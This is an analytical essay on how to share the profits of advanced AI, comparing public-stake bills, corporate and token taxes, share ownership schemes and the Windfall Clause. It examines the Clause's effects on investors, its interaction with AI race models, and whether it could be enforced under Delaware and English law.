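In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of respondents favored the bill. The polling company, which published the survey as its own research, polled 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, the day Sanders introduced the bill and the day after. It weighted the sample to match the population on age, income, education, past vote and other characteristics.

The poll asked whether people supported or opposed a bill that would require AI companies to give 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that "a Senator" had proposed it. Of these 849 people, 69% supported the bill (21% strongly and 48% somewhat). The other 841 read that the senator was Sanders, and 64% of them supported it. The margin of error is about 4 points for each half, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

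In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the version without Sanders's name. Republican support was 48% for the version with his name.

Respondents could not answer "don't know", although a third or more chose a similar answer to several other questions in the survey. The question followed a long series of questions about anxiety, job losses and the dangers of AI. It did not mention that the companies would receive nothing in return, that the government would vote the shares, or that pension savers would bear part of the cost. The result is good evidence that the idea appeals to people when they first hear it, but much weaker evidence that 69% would still support the bill after a campaign against it.

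## The case for ordinary taxes and ordinary investing

The federal corporate tax already takes a large part of an AI company's profits without taking any of its shares. At the 21% rate, a developer that earned 1% of GWP, or $1.24 trillion at the 2026 level, would owe about $260 billion a year, compared with $11 billion under the illustrative Windfall Clause schedule. Raising the rate by one percentage point would bring in another $12.4 billion, more than the entire Clause payment. At the current rate, the tax would collect more than the Clause until profits reached about 11% of GWP, though deductions and profits recorded abroad would narrow the gap.

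A tax also doesn't require anyone to guess which companies will succeed. The Clause binds only the developers that sign it, and a donated stake pays only if its donor does well. The corporate tax applies to whichever company earns the profit, whether that is a chip maker, a bank that uses AI to cut its costs, or a developer that does not exist yet.

Congress can tax the owners as well. A founder who sells shares at a profit owes capital gains tax, while a charity or pension fund that sells the same shares usually owes none. A claim on the company is less targeted because it takes the same fraction from every ordinary shareholder. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shareholders who would pay under the Clause are not rich, and that workers may bear part of the cost. But capital gains tax also has a large gap, since owners owe nothing until they sell. Anthropic's value rose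 by about $250 billion on its first day of trading, but that increase did not by itself create a tax bill.

A government that wants its citizens to own part of the AI industry can use tax revenue to buy shares in AI companies on the stock market. It can also buy shares in other industries in case AI companies do worse than expected.

### Tax against a private pledge

O'Keefe and colleagues grant that taxation has two advantages over their Windfall Clause. Decisions by democratic institutions are often more legitimate than those of a company and a private distributor, and a state has more resources and power to make a company pay. The Clause also cannot block a tax, because a private contract does not override tax law.

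*The Windfall Clause* argues for a pledge because, in 2020, taxing an AI windfall and distributing the money globally did not seem politically feasible, whereas companies might agree to donate. Companies may also resist a pledge less than a tax, because they get public credit for giving money away and little for paying tax. This argument is strongest while a windfall is remote. OpenAI and Anthropic can already afford to lobby against a tax, and a generous pledge might now have a substantial expected cost for them too.

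The argument about reach has held up better. Countries with no AI developer would have to find their own way to tax a foreign one, and some could not. A distributor could pay for projects in those countries, or give the money to their governments if the governments would spend it better. O’Keefe and colleagues point out that governments often fund domestic projects when foreign ones would do more good per dollar. Congress could send part of a windfall tax abroad, but the people who benefited could not vote for the members who approved it.

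### A tax on AI use

Developers often charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text (such as part of a word) that a model reads or produces. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that researchers should work out how to tax tokens at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sells.

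A tax on token revenue would raise money even from developers that have sales but no profits. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a claim on its profits would have paid nothing. If all of its $17 billion in revenue had come from taxable tokens, a 10% tax would have raised $1.7 billion. The tax would also collect as much from ten medium-sized developers as from one large developer with the same total sales, whereas the Clause largely misses profits spread over several companies.

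The country where the customer lives would collect the tax on tokens. A multinational can lower its corporate tax by transferring its software to an affiliate in a low-tax country and recording the profits there, but it cannot move its customers so easily. Argentina could tax the tokens that Argentines buy even if the developer, its data centers and its profits were all elsewhere.

But the proposal has a large exemption. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its call center staff with AI might therefore pay no token tax. This conflicts with another of their aims, removing the tax advantage that AI has over human workers.

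Falling prices would also reduce revenue from a token tax. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, partly because a more efficient model still produces the same number of tokens. But they define the tax as a percentage of the price, so if competition halved the price of a token, the tax would raise half as much from the same use. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but it would be highest relative to price for the cheapest models.

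To protect innovation, they suggest that governments could wait to apply the tax until AI profits reach transformative levels. This would bring back a profit trigger and the problem that a developer can grow enormously without reporting a profit.

A tax on tokens is not yet practical to collect. The cloud company that runs a model would first check the developer's token count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. Irwin and colleagues say that only the last step would work at present, because nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two. A company that runs a free model on its own computers would also avoid the tax, because it buys no tokens. The United States might retaliate, as it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest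 that countries adopt the tax as a group.

Developers may also raise their prices to cover a token tax. To the extent they can, users pay the tax and the developers' owners keep their windfall. A token tax is therefore more promising as a way to replace lost wage taxes than to share extraordinary profits.

### Who controls the capital

A government that has raised the money still has to decide what to give people. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) classifies the main proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that produces the income. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots able to do most human work. The table lists the proposals from least control to most.

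| Approach | What people receive | Who controls the capital | Whether people can sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners | No, they own none |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Private owners, subject to tax and regulation | No; the law might also limit borrowing against future payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder | No, the state holds it |
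| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | Each citizen | Yes, unless the law restricts sales |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that its owner can direct, shut down or destroy | Each citizen, physically as well as legally | Yes, unless the law restricts sales |

The Sanders bill proposes a sovereign wealth fund, while Altman's 2021 plan to give citizens shares every year is closer to universal basic capital. The Windfall Clause resembles philanthropy, except that a contract would bind the donors. According to Trammell and Ho, nobody proposes relying on the continued goodwill of the rich.

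Advocates of giving people capital note that democracy and the welfare state grew when employers and governments needed workers, who could strike. If machines did the work, a government might stop paying a basic income and lose little. Citizens who owned shares would still receive dividends, even if the company moved abroad. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. Shareholders also depend on the state to protect their property, and a government strong enough to abolish a basic income could probably confiscate shares too, though that might be harder.

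For shareholders, the right to sell matters as much as the right to vote. If people can sell their shares immediately, many who need money will, and most buyers will already be wealthy. If they cannot sell, a family cannot use its shares to pay a large medical bill. Trammell and Ho compare this to the choice between giving people cash and giving them food stamps, since anyone who receives cash can buy shares with it.

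There are three possible reasons to hand out capital anyway. People may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership may give the rich dangerous power over everyone else, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. The argument about power best supports restricting sales of that capital, because each person who sells adds slightly to a danger that everyone shares.

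### Buying in at the market price

People can also acquire capital without any special transfer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that corporations develop AGI and that people, pension funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them or impose confiscatory taxes. A compulsory transfer of half the shares would presumably break that promise. Bostrom hopes that foreign powers with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

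Outsiders can already buy shares in some AI developers. When Bostrom wrote in June 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private, and most people could invest in them only indirectly. SpaceX, which has a large AI business, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The offering was a little over 5% of the company, so individual investors could get at most about 1% of the company through that allocation. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy more on the stock exchange.

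The obvious objection to ordinary investing is that people without savings cannot buy shares. If a share rises tenfold, someone who invested $100 gains $900, and someone who invested $1 million gains $9 million. Bostrom calls this inequity unfortunate but asks what the alternative is. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It would be about 0.96 for an AGI project that the American government owned on behalf of all Americans equally, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have no stake in the project.

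The first figure is a rough guess, based partly on American data, and both describe extreme inequality. The comparison also leaves out the more generous options, such as a windfall payment divided equally among everyone in the world, which would have a Gini coefficient of 0. Bostrom expects such globally inclusive plans to fail because those in power won't support them, and he suggests that governments and charities buy shares on behalf of the poor.

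According to *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, Wei Dai objected that the open investment model would reward founders and early investors for making AI more dangerous. Bostrom replied that punishing people retroactively for following existing incentives might be wrong, and that higher taxes would be compatible with his model as long as they did not approach 100%.

Buying shares at a fair price transfers no wealth to the buyer. A public fund that pays $87.5 billion for 5% of Anthropic gets shares worth $87.5 billion, and it gains only if they do better than what the fund could have bought instead. If the fund received the same shares as a gift, it would immediately be $87.5 billion richer.

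The buyer also needs money. Norway had oil revenue, and its fund now owns shares in thousands of companies, including more than 2% of all European shares. The fund is worth over $390,000 per citizen, according to the British magazine Prospect. The United States runs a deficit and would probably have to borrow. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives a yield of 5.02% on ten-year government bonds for December 4. At that rate, borrowing $87.5 billion would cost about $4.4 billion a year in interest, and the shares might pay no dividends for a long time.

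### Who ends up with the gains

Cash pledges and stakes in developers produce large sums only if the developers keep much of the value that AI creates, and they may not. If several companies offer similar models, customers can switch, and prices fall toward costs. If chips are scarce, developers bid against one another for them, and the chip makers profit. Bostrom himself notes that competition among AGI companies could eliminate a substantial part of their potential profits.

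Suppose AI services are worth $1 trillion a year to their users, and building and running the necessary chips and data centers really costs $100 billion. The remaining $900 billion is a gain for somebody. The table shows three hypothetical ways to divide this gain, ignoring developers' other costs, and what several claims would yield in each case before anyone changes their behavior.

| Billions of dollars a year | One dominant developer | Competing developers, plentiful chips | Competing developers, scarce chips |
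|---|---|---|---|
| Users pay developers | 700 | 130 | 620 |
| Developers pay suppliers | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Users' gain | 300 | 870 | 380 |
| Developers' profit | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Suppliers' profit | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Windfall Clause, signed by developers only | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of all developers' profit | 25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 21% tax on developers and suppliers | 126 | 6.3 | 109 |
| 10% token tax on all sales | 70 | 13 | 62 |

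When chips are plentiful, developers pay their suppliers a total of $120 billion, only $20 billion above the real cost, and users get almost the entire gain. A stake in every developer is then nearly worthless, although AI is as useful as before. The windfall to share is also smaller, because people already benefit through lower prices. But saving a few hundred dollars a year on cheaper services is little comfort to someone who has lost a job to AI.

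When chips are scarce, there is a windfall, but it goes to companies that never signed a pledge. The corporate tax collects almost as much as it would from a dominant developer. It also applies to whatever part of their gain business users keep as profit, but not to the benefit to households.

### One developer, all developers or the whole market

A fund that buys shares faces the same uncertainty. Suppose it has $100 to invest and can choose among one of five equally valued developers, all five of them, or a broad index. The index holds 5% in developers, 15% in chip and data center companies and 80% in everything else. With invented returns, the $100 might become:

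| Outcome | One developer | All five | Broad index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer rises tenfold and the rest fail; suppliers rise 50%; other companies fall 10% | $1,000 or nothing | $200 | $105 |
| Users gain: developers fall 80%, suppliers fall 40%, other companies rise 40% | $20 | $20 | $122 |
| Chip makers gain: developers fall 80%, suppliers triple, other companies rise 10% | $20 | $20 | $134 |

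If one of five developers wins, a fund that picks one at random has a one in five chance of getting $1,000, or $200 on average. A fund that holds all five gets $200 for certain, which is why Bostrom suggests that investors worried about a single winner hold every plausible contender. But owning them all doesn't protect investors when competition hurts every developer at once.

The index does reasonably well wherever the gains go, but it rises least when one company dominates, because that company takes business from the others. A citizen who wants insurance against that outcome needs a larger stake in the developers than the index provides.

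An American stock index is also less diversified than it looks. Seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up roughly a third of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022, according to Prospect. When AI shares fell on November 5, 2026, the index lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). An index of chip makers fell by as much as 11.2% that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, delays to data centers and the returns on AI spending.

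Shares fell again on December 4, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target. AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). A fund with $100 billion in Nvidia would have lost $7.8 billion that day, compared with $1.5 billion if the money had been in the S&P 500. Xinhua reported that most shares outside technology held up better. Government bonds rose in price, so a fund that also held bonds would have lost less.

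A single developer's share price can move even faster. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's opening rally ended within minutes. By the end of the day, buyers at the opening price were down about 13%, while buyers at the offer price were up about 17%.

Price changes over a few weeks are poor evidence of what AI companies will earn over decades, and a fund that can wait may recover its losses. A fund that sells shares to make annual payments has to sell more after prices fall, so it gains less from any recovery. Basing payments on the fund's average value over several years would make cuts to the payments smaller, but the fund would have to sell even more shares while prices were low.

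## Whether a pledge drives investors to rival firms

If two developers have the same prospects and share price, investors may prefer the one that has pledged nothing to outsiders, because it leaves more for shareholders. A signatory might then struggle to raise money for chips and data centers, and could lose to a less generous rival. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, particularly because the companies willing to sign may also be the more public-spirited ones. They concede that if a Windfall Clause unavoidably creates perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

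### Paying in shares

Their tentative answer is to pay the recipient in shares. The company could then sell investors new preferred shares whose claim on windfall profits ranks ahead of the recipient's.

A reader with five years' experience as an equity analyst found this confusing and considered what it might mean. If the company merely pays in shares instead of cash, little changes, because it can easily convert one into the other. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and one that has to issue $1 billion of shares can spend the same amount buying back others. The other shareholders bear the same cost either way.

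Ranking ahead of the recipient does not help investors much either. Priority matters when a company has too little money to pay everyone, and such a company has no windfall and owes the recipient nothing. The pledge costs investors money only if the company does extremely well, and by then they usually hold ordinary shares. For example, the Japanese investment company SoftBank negotiated for preferred shares in OpenAI. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), these shares automatically become ordinary shares when OpenAI goes public.

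The company could instead exempt new shares from the pledge. Suppose a company with 80 shares pledges up to 50% of its profits and then sells 10 exempt shares. The most it can owe is now 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%. This protects the new investors, but a start-up sells shares many times and also pays its staff in them. If each round of exempt shares makes up a fifth of the enlarged company, the maximum falls to 16.4% after five rounds and 5.4% after ten. The analyst imagined the original shares shrinking to about 1% of the company, which then eliminates the pledge by selling a few more exempt shares and using the money to buy the originals back.

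The fall to 44.4% need not hurt the recipient. If the new money raises profits by an eighth, 44.4% of the larger profit equals 50% of the old one. The buyback does destroy the claim, but the terms could forbid it. Even with buybacks forbidden, a pledge meant to share half of an enormous windfall might end up sharing a twentieth.

### Junior shares and the price of new money

The company would issue junior shares to a trust at signing, and no investor would be exempt from the trust's claim. New investors can see the claim and pay less for their ordinary shares because of it.

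Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and the junior shares have a present value of $2 billion, which leaves the ordinary shares worth $98 billion. An investor who puts in $10 billion should then receive 10/108 of the ordinary shares, or 9.26%, instead of the 10/110, or 9.09%, they would receive without a pledge. The investor's stake is worth $10 billion in both cases. The people who held the shares at signing bear the whole cost, because their stake falls from $100 billion to $98 billion.

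So a fairly priced pledge gives new investors no reason to choose a rival firm, but it makes raising money more expensive for the company. In this example, the company has to issue 2% more shares to raise the same $10 billion. That 2% is small compared with how far AI companies' share prices can move in a day.

The handicap grows as a windfall becomes more likely. Suppose the company would be worth $2 trillion in today's money if a windfall came, with $200 billion of that going to the junior shares, and about $81 billion otherwise:

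| Chance of a windfall | Company value | Value of junior shares | Stake for $10 billion without a pledge | Stake with a pledge | Extra shares the company must issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | $2 billion | 9.09% | 9.26% | 2.0% |
| 10% | $273 billion | $20 billion | 3.54% | 3.81% | 7.9% |
| 50% | $1,040 billion | $100 billion | 0.95% | 1.05% | 10.6% |

Owners who sign when the chance is 1% still do well if it rises to 10%, because their ordinary shares increase in value from $98 billion to about $253 billion.

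This assumes that investors agree on the chance of a windfall. Suppose the market puts it at 1% and one investor believes it is 10%. By that investor's estimate, a dollar buys $2.58 of value in the signatory's shares and $2.73 in those of an identical company without a pledge, so the investor will choose the rival. People who put billions into AI developers are presumably more optimistic than most, so junior shares may not remove the problem. A weaker effect helps the signatory. The analyst noted that technology investors often ignore dilution, and many companies leave share-based pay out of their adjusted earnings.

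### What OpenAI's investors would accept

OpenAI's profit cap was far harsher on investors than any of these pledges, because they gave up all returns above it. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors wanted to back the company but "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity". In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions (OpenAI, 2025). He also noted that Anthropic and xAI already had the more standard structure OpenAI was about to adopt.

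In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, though it planned to have other investors provide some of the money. Half of the total depended on OpenAI replacing its rules for dividing profits by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. OpenAI did so in October, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

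This is the best real evidence for the worry, though it also shows that a capped company could raise $20 billion in a single deal. The restructuring changed several things at once, so the cap may not explain all of SoftBank's reluctance. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman wanted a structure that was easier to understand and would make acquisitions simpler.

The new structure still includes the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, which pays an outsider only after great success. In February 2026, four months after OpenAI announced the structure, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) puts its total investment at $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. SoftBank, which had withheld money because of the cap, evidently accepted the warrant, though perhaps only because the warrant is small.

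### A pledge that every competitor signs

A pledge cannot drive investors to rival firms if every rival has signed it too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out when competing firms would all want to sign. They add a pledge to an earlier model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which safety precautions slow a firm down.

Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest firm wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Bova and colleagues call *e* enmity. It measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0, where a firm does not mind losing, to 1, where losing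 is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.25 higher than the runner-up's and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety to 0.25, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.25. Staying behind is worth half of 0.5, which is also 0.25, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it rises as *e* falls and losing becomes less bad.

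A pledge makes losing less bad for a firm because the winner gives a share of the prize to causes that the losers may also value. Donation enmity measures how little a firm values the donation, from 0, where it likes the donation as much as winning the prize itself, to 1, where it considers the donation no better than a disaster. If the firms pledge the whole prize, the winner and the losers get the same payoff, so no firm gains by cutting safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero.

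The main example has two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5. The formulas in the paper then give these results for different pledges:

| Share of the prize pledged | Disaster risk, donation enmity 0.3 | Each firm's expected payoff | Disaster risk, donation enmity 0.5 | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.59 | 21% | 0.56 |
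| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 16% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.50 |

A pledge always lowers the risk here, but the firms benefit only if they like the causes enough. They gain from pledging everything when donation enmity is below about 0.42. A 20% pledge, the rate in the main bracket of the illustrative cash schedule, lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk of disaster without a pledge is 45%, and the firms gain from pledging everything at any donation enmity up to about 0.67. They would sign even if they somewhat preferred a rival's victory to the donation, because the pledge protects them from that risk.

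Firms that already know who is ahead can often agree on a smaller pledge. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough for full safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader far enough ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from signing.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has joined, so no firm ever has a rival without a pledge. The model also has no investors. If a firm acted solely for shareholders who cared only about their own returns, donation enmity would be 1, and the pledge would reduce the firms' payoffs by the full share pledged without changing their safety. A firm therefore has reason to sign only if its managers or owners value the causes, or gain in some other way when the causes receive the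 money.

The model also assumes that a firm cannot earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that every signatory pays what it pledged. A firm that expected to earn its windfall safely would not get the safety benefit that makes the pledge worthwhile.

### Control over the donations

A pledge could make the AI race worse if the winner decides where the money goes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online post, argues that control of a vast charitable budget would itself be a prize. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that makes a windfall. Without a pledge, the executive gets 10% of the profits. If the company gives away half its profits, the executive gets 5% and may control how another 50% is spent. An executive with strong political views might prefer the second arrangement, and might race harder to keep that control from a rival with opposite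 views.

The post also notes that ordinary shareholding already makes the race slightly less intense. Rival executives and their backers often own shares across the stock market, so they gain something when a competitor wins. A pledge reduces that gain.

The objection can be added to the Bova model by dropping its assumption that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner controls the donated money, it may value a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, while the losers value its donations no more than its profits. Every payoff is then the same as without a pledge, so the risk in the main example stays at 23% even if the firms pledge everything.

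The post proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. It discusses equal payments to all people, the United Nations, the American government and a class of investors without votes, and describes drawbacks to most of them. A commenter replied that the 2020 report already proposes trusts that the developer would not control. The post's author answered that no company was known to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have wide discretion over its design. The objection therefore depends on how the pledge is drafted, applying fully to a promise that leaves the recipient open and much less to junior shares that an independent trust already holds.

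### How much of the race is about the prize

Even with neutral beneficiaries, the effect on racing depends on how large a share of the prize the pledge removes. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two developers deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Both would suffer the same catastrophe whichever of them caused it, so its size drops out when a developer compares going first with going second. Only the prize and the cost of deployment are left. If *I* is that cost, *π* the chance that deployment is safe and *S* the loser's share of the prize, a developer deploys once the prize is worth

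*I* / (*π* × (1 − 2*S*))

Suppose deployment costs 1 unit and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each developer loses 10 units if it is unsafe. If the winner takes the whole prize, developers deploy once the prize reaches 1.25 units, but the two of them together don't gain on average until it reaches 6.25. Giving the loser 40% of the prize raises the threshold for deploying to 6.25.

Tan presents the Windfall Clause as a way to guarantee the loser such a share, but the Clause pays a distributor, not the losing developer. If neither developer values what the distributor does, the pledge has to be 80% to have the same effect. A 20% pledge raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 1.56. Paying the losing developers' investors directly would work better, but it would probably violate antitrust law, according to *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*.

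Tan's result that a greater danger does not slow the race conflicts with *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two profit-seeking firms that can pause while safety research catches up. In that model, a low risk of disaster keeps the firms racing, and a high risk has the opposite effect, according to the summary in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The results differ largely because a developer that holds back in Tan's model is still exposed to its rival's deployment, whereas firms that pause together reduce the danger.

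Gan's own model has three laboratories and is meant to measure how much of their speed comes from competition for the prize. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If a head start were half as decisive in winning the prize, the race would take 29 months and the chance would be 49%.

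Those probabilities are assumptions for a scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The importance of competition is therefore partly assumed. Gan does not model a pledge, but the formula can be used to make a rough estimate of its effect. If the laboratories placed no value on the donation, giving away 20% of the prize would weaken the competitive incentive by only about a ninth, because each laboratory also has other value at stake.

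Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, since its rivals slow down only partly. A pledge by a single developer probably has the same weakness, and it also leaves investors free to move to rivals that haven't pledged. Agreement among the leading American companies is at least possible, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026. But no Chinese developer signed it, and it has no penalties. If a joint Windfall Clause also lacked penalties, each signatory would have to trust its rivals to pay.

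## Whether the promise can be enforced in court

Developers that sign a joint pledge would trust one another more if a court could make each of them pay. A shareholder could sue a company for signing the pledge, or the recipient could sue it for not paying. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the pledge to survive a shareholder's lawsuit in Delaware, and they are probably right for a company with a remote chance of a windfall. Winning the recipient's lawsuit looks harder than defending against the shareholder's, especially if the company arranges its affairs so that it never reports a windfall.

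### Whether directors may sign

The directors of a Delaware company must act in its interests, but the business judgment rule can protect a decision to give away profits. Under this rule, a judge will not overrule directors who are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and honestly believe it will benefit the company. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found a handful of modern challenges to corporate gifts, and no American court struck down the gift in any of them.

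Delaware courts require a gift to be reasonable. As a loose guide, they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the two sides disagreed over whether a gift to build a museum for the chief executive's art collection came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The Delaware Supreme Court let the gift stand without settling the question.

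Under the illustrative cash schedule, a signatory would owe more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of gross world product. A judge who looked only at the year of payment might find that unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the directors' decision as of the time they made it, so the relevant figure is the expected cost at signing, which is $649 million in their example.

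O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with Mark Zuckerberg's 2005 stock options. A gain of $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for running a company as small as Facebook was then, but nobody knew in 2005 what the shares would be worth. They add that the options technically had no value when granted, because the exercise price equaled the market price. Exercising them immediately would have earned no profit, but an option on a fast-growing company is worth something from the first day, even if these options were worth far less then than they were later.

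*England & Wales & Windfalls*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post written by a law student, points out a weakness in the comparison. Stock options give an executive a reason to make the company more valuable. A windfall pledge has no such effect, so directors need other benefits to justify it, such as easier recruitment or a lower risk of hostile regulation.

The defense also weakens as a windfall approaches, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if one were imminent. For a company with a 10% chance of a windfall starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $110 billion, and goodwill could hardly be worth that much. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI probably have more freedom, because the company must pursue its mission as well as profit.

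English courts are even more reluctant to second-guess directors. They step in only if the directors acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have made. English law also sets no limit on the size of charitable gifts. Chinese company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", but O'Keefe and colleagues, who are not experts in Chinese law, describe that provision as aspirational and unenforceable.

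### How long shareholders have to object

A Delaware shareholder generally has three years from the signing of the pledge to sue, even if the shareholder did not know about it. Later payments do not start a new three-year period. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.* (1993), a company had agreed in 1986 to charter seven ships for ten years, and shareholders sued in 1990 over an alleged conflict of interest. The court rejected their argument that each payment was a new wrong, because the payments only carried out a contract the company had already made.

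The three-year limit is a reason to sign early. If a company signs in 2026, its shareholders' right to challenge the pledge will normally expire in 2029, seven years before a first windfall in 2036. Courts treat the limit as a strong guideline but can relax it in unusual circumstances. A later decision to enlarge the pledge would presumably start a new three-year period.

A shareholder who sued in time might still fail to stop the payments. Even if the directors had breached their duties, a Delaware court would weigh the harm to others before issuing an order, and it rarely takes contract rights away from an innocent party. In a 2012 case about the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought the shareholders would probably win but refused to rewrite the deal, because the buyer had never agreed to the terms they wanted. A charity that had helped directors conceal the cost of a pledge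 might not get the same protection.

### What makes a gift binding

Contract law mainly enforces exchanges, and a bare promise of a gift often cannot be enforced in court. American courts make an exception for charities. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise to donate is binding even if the charity cannot show that it relied on the money. Courts in California and New York still want evidence of reliance. A distributor could provide it by hiring staff and preparing to spend the windfall.

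A court might then limit the award to what the distributor had spent in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think this unlikely, and cite a 1902 California case in which the court enforced a promise of $2,000 in full although the other side had spent only about $1,500. The case is weak support for a much larger claim. If a distributor had spent $50 million on preparations and sued for $258 billion, the amount due on profits of 2% of GWP, its claim would be more than 5,000 times its outlay.

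The distributor can make the pledge an ordinary contract by promising something in return, such as running aid programs under the company's name. Courts do not ask whether the two sides exchanged equal value, and English judges once accepted three chocolate wrappers as sufficient. English law also enforces a one-sided promise if the company makes it in a deed, a formal signed document, but a recipient who gave nothing in return cannot get a court order forcing the company to perform it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends both a deed and a genuine exchange.

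### What an English court would award

English law matters because Google's AI laboratory DeepMind is an English company and businesses around the world often choose English law for their contracts. The usual remedy for a broken promise is damages, a sum of money meant to put the recipient where it would have been if the company had kept it.

If a company has reported a windfall and refuses to pay, the court can calculate the debt from the company's accounts. The loss is much harder to calculate if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling its most promising technology before that technology has earned much. The recipient has then lost only a chance of future payments. English judges will estimate the value of a lost chance, but they award nothing if the chance is "remote speculation".

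The recipient would have to show that a system with modest sales might well have earned more than 1% of world output, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Judges may find earnings on that scale less far-fetched now that Anthropic is worth about $1.75 trillion, but the developer's lawyers could reply that much smaller profits would justify that valuation.

The contract could have a panel of experts set the damages, since courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the developer would presumably want AI skeptics on the panel, and experts chosen at signing may turn out to be poor forecasters decades later.

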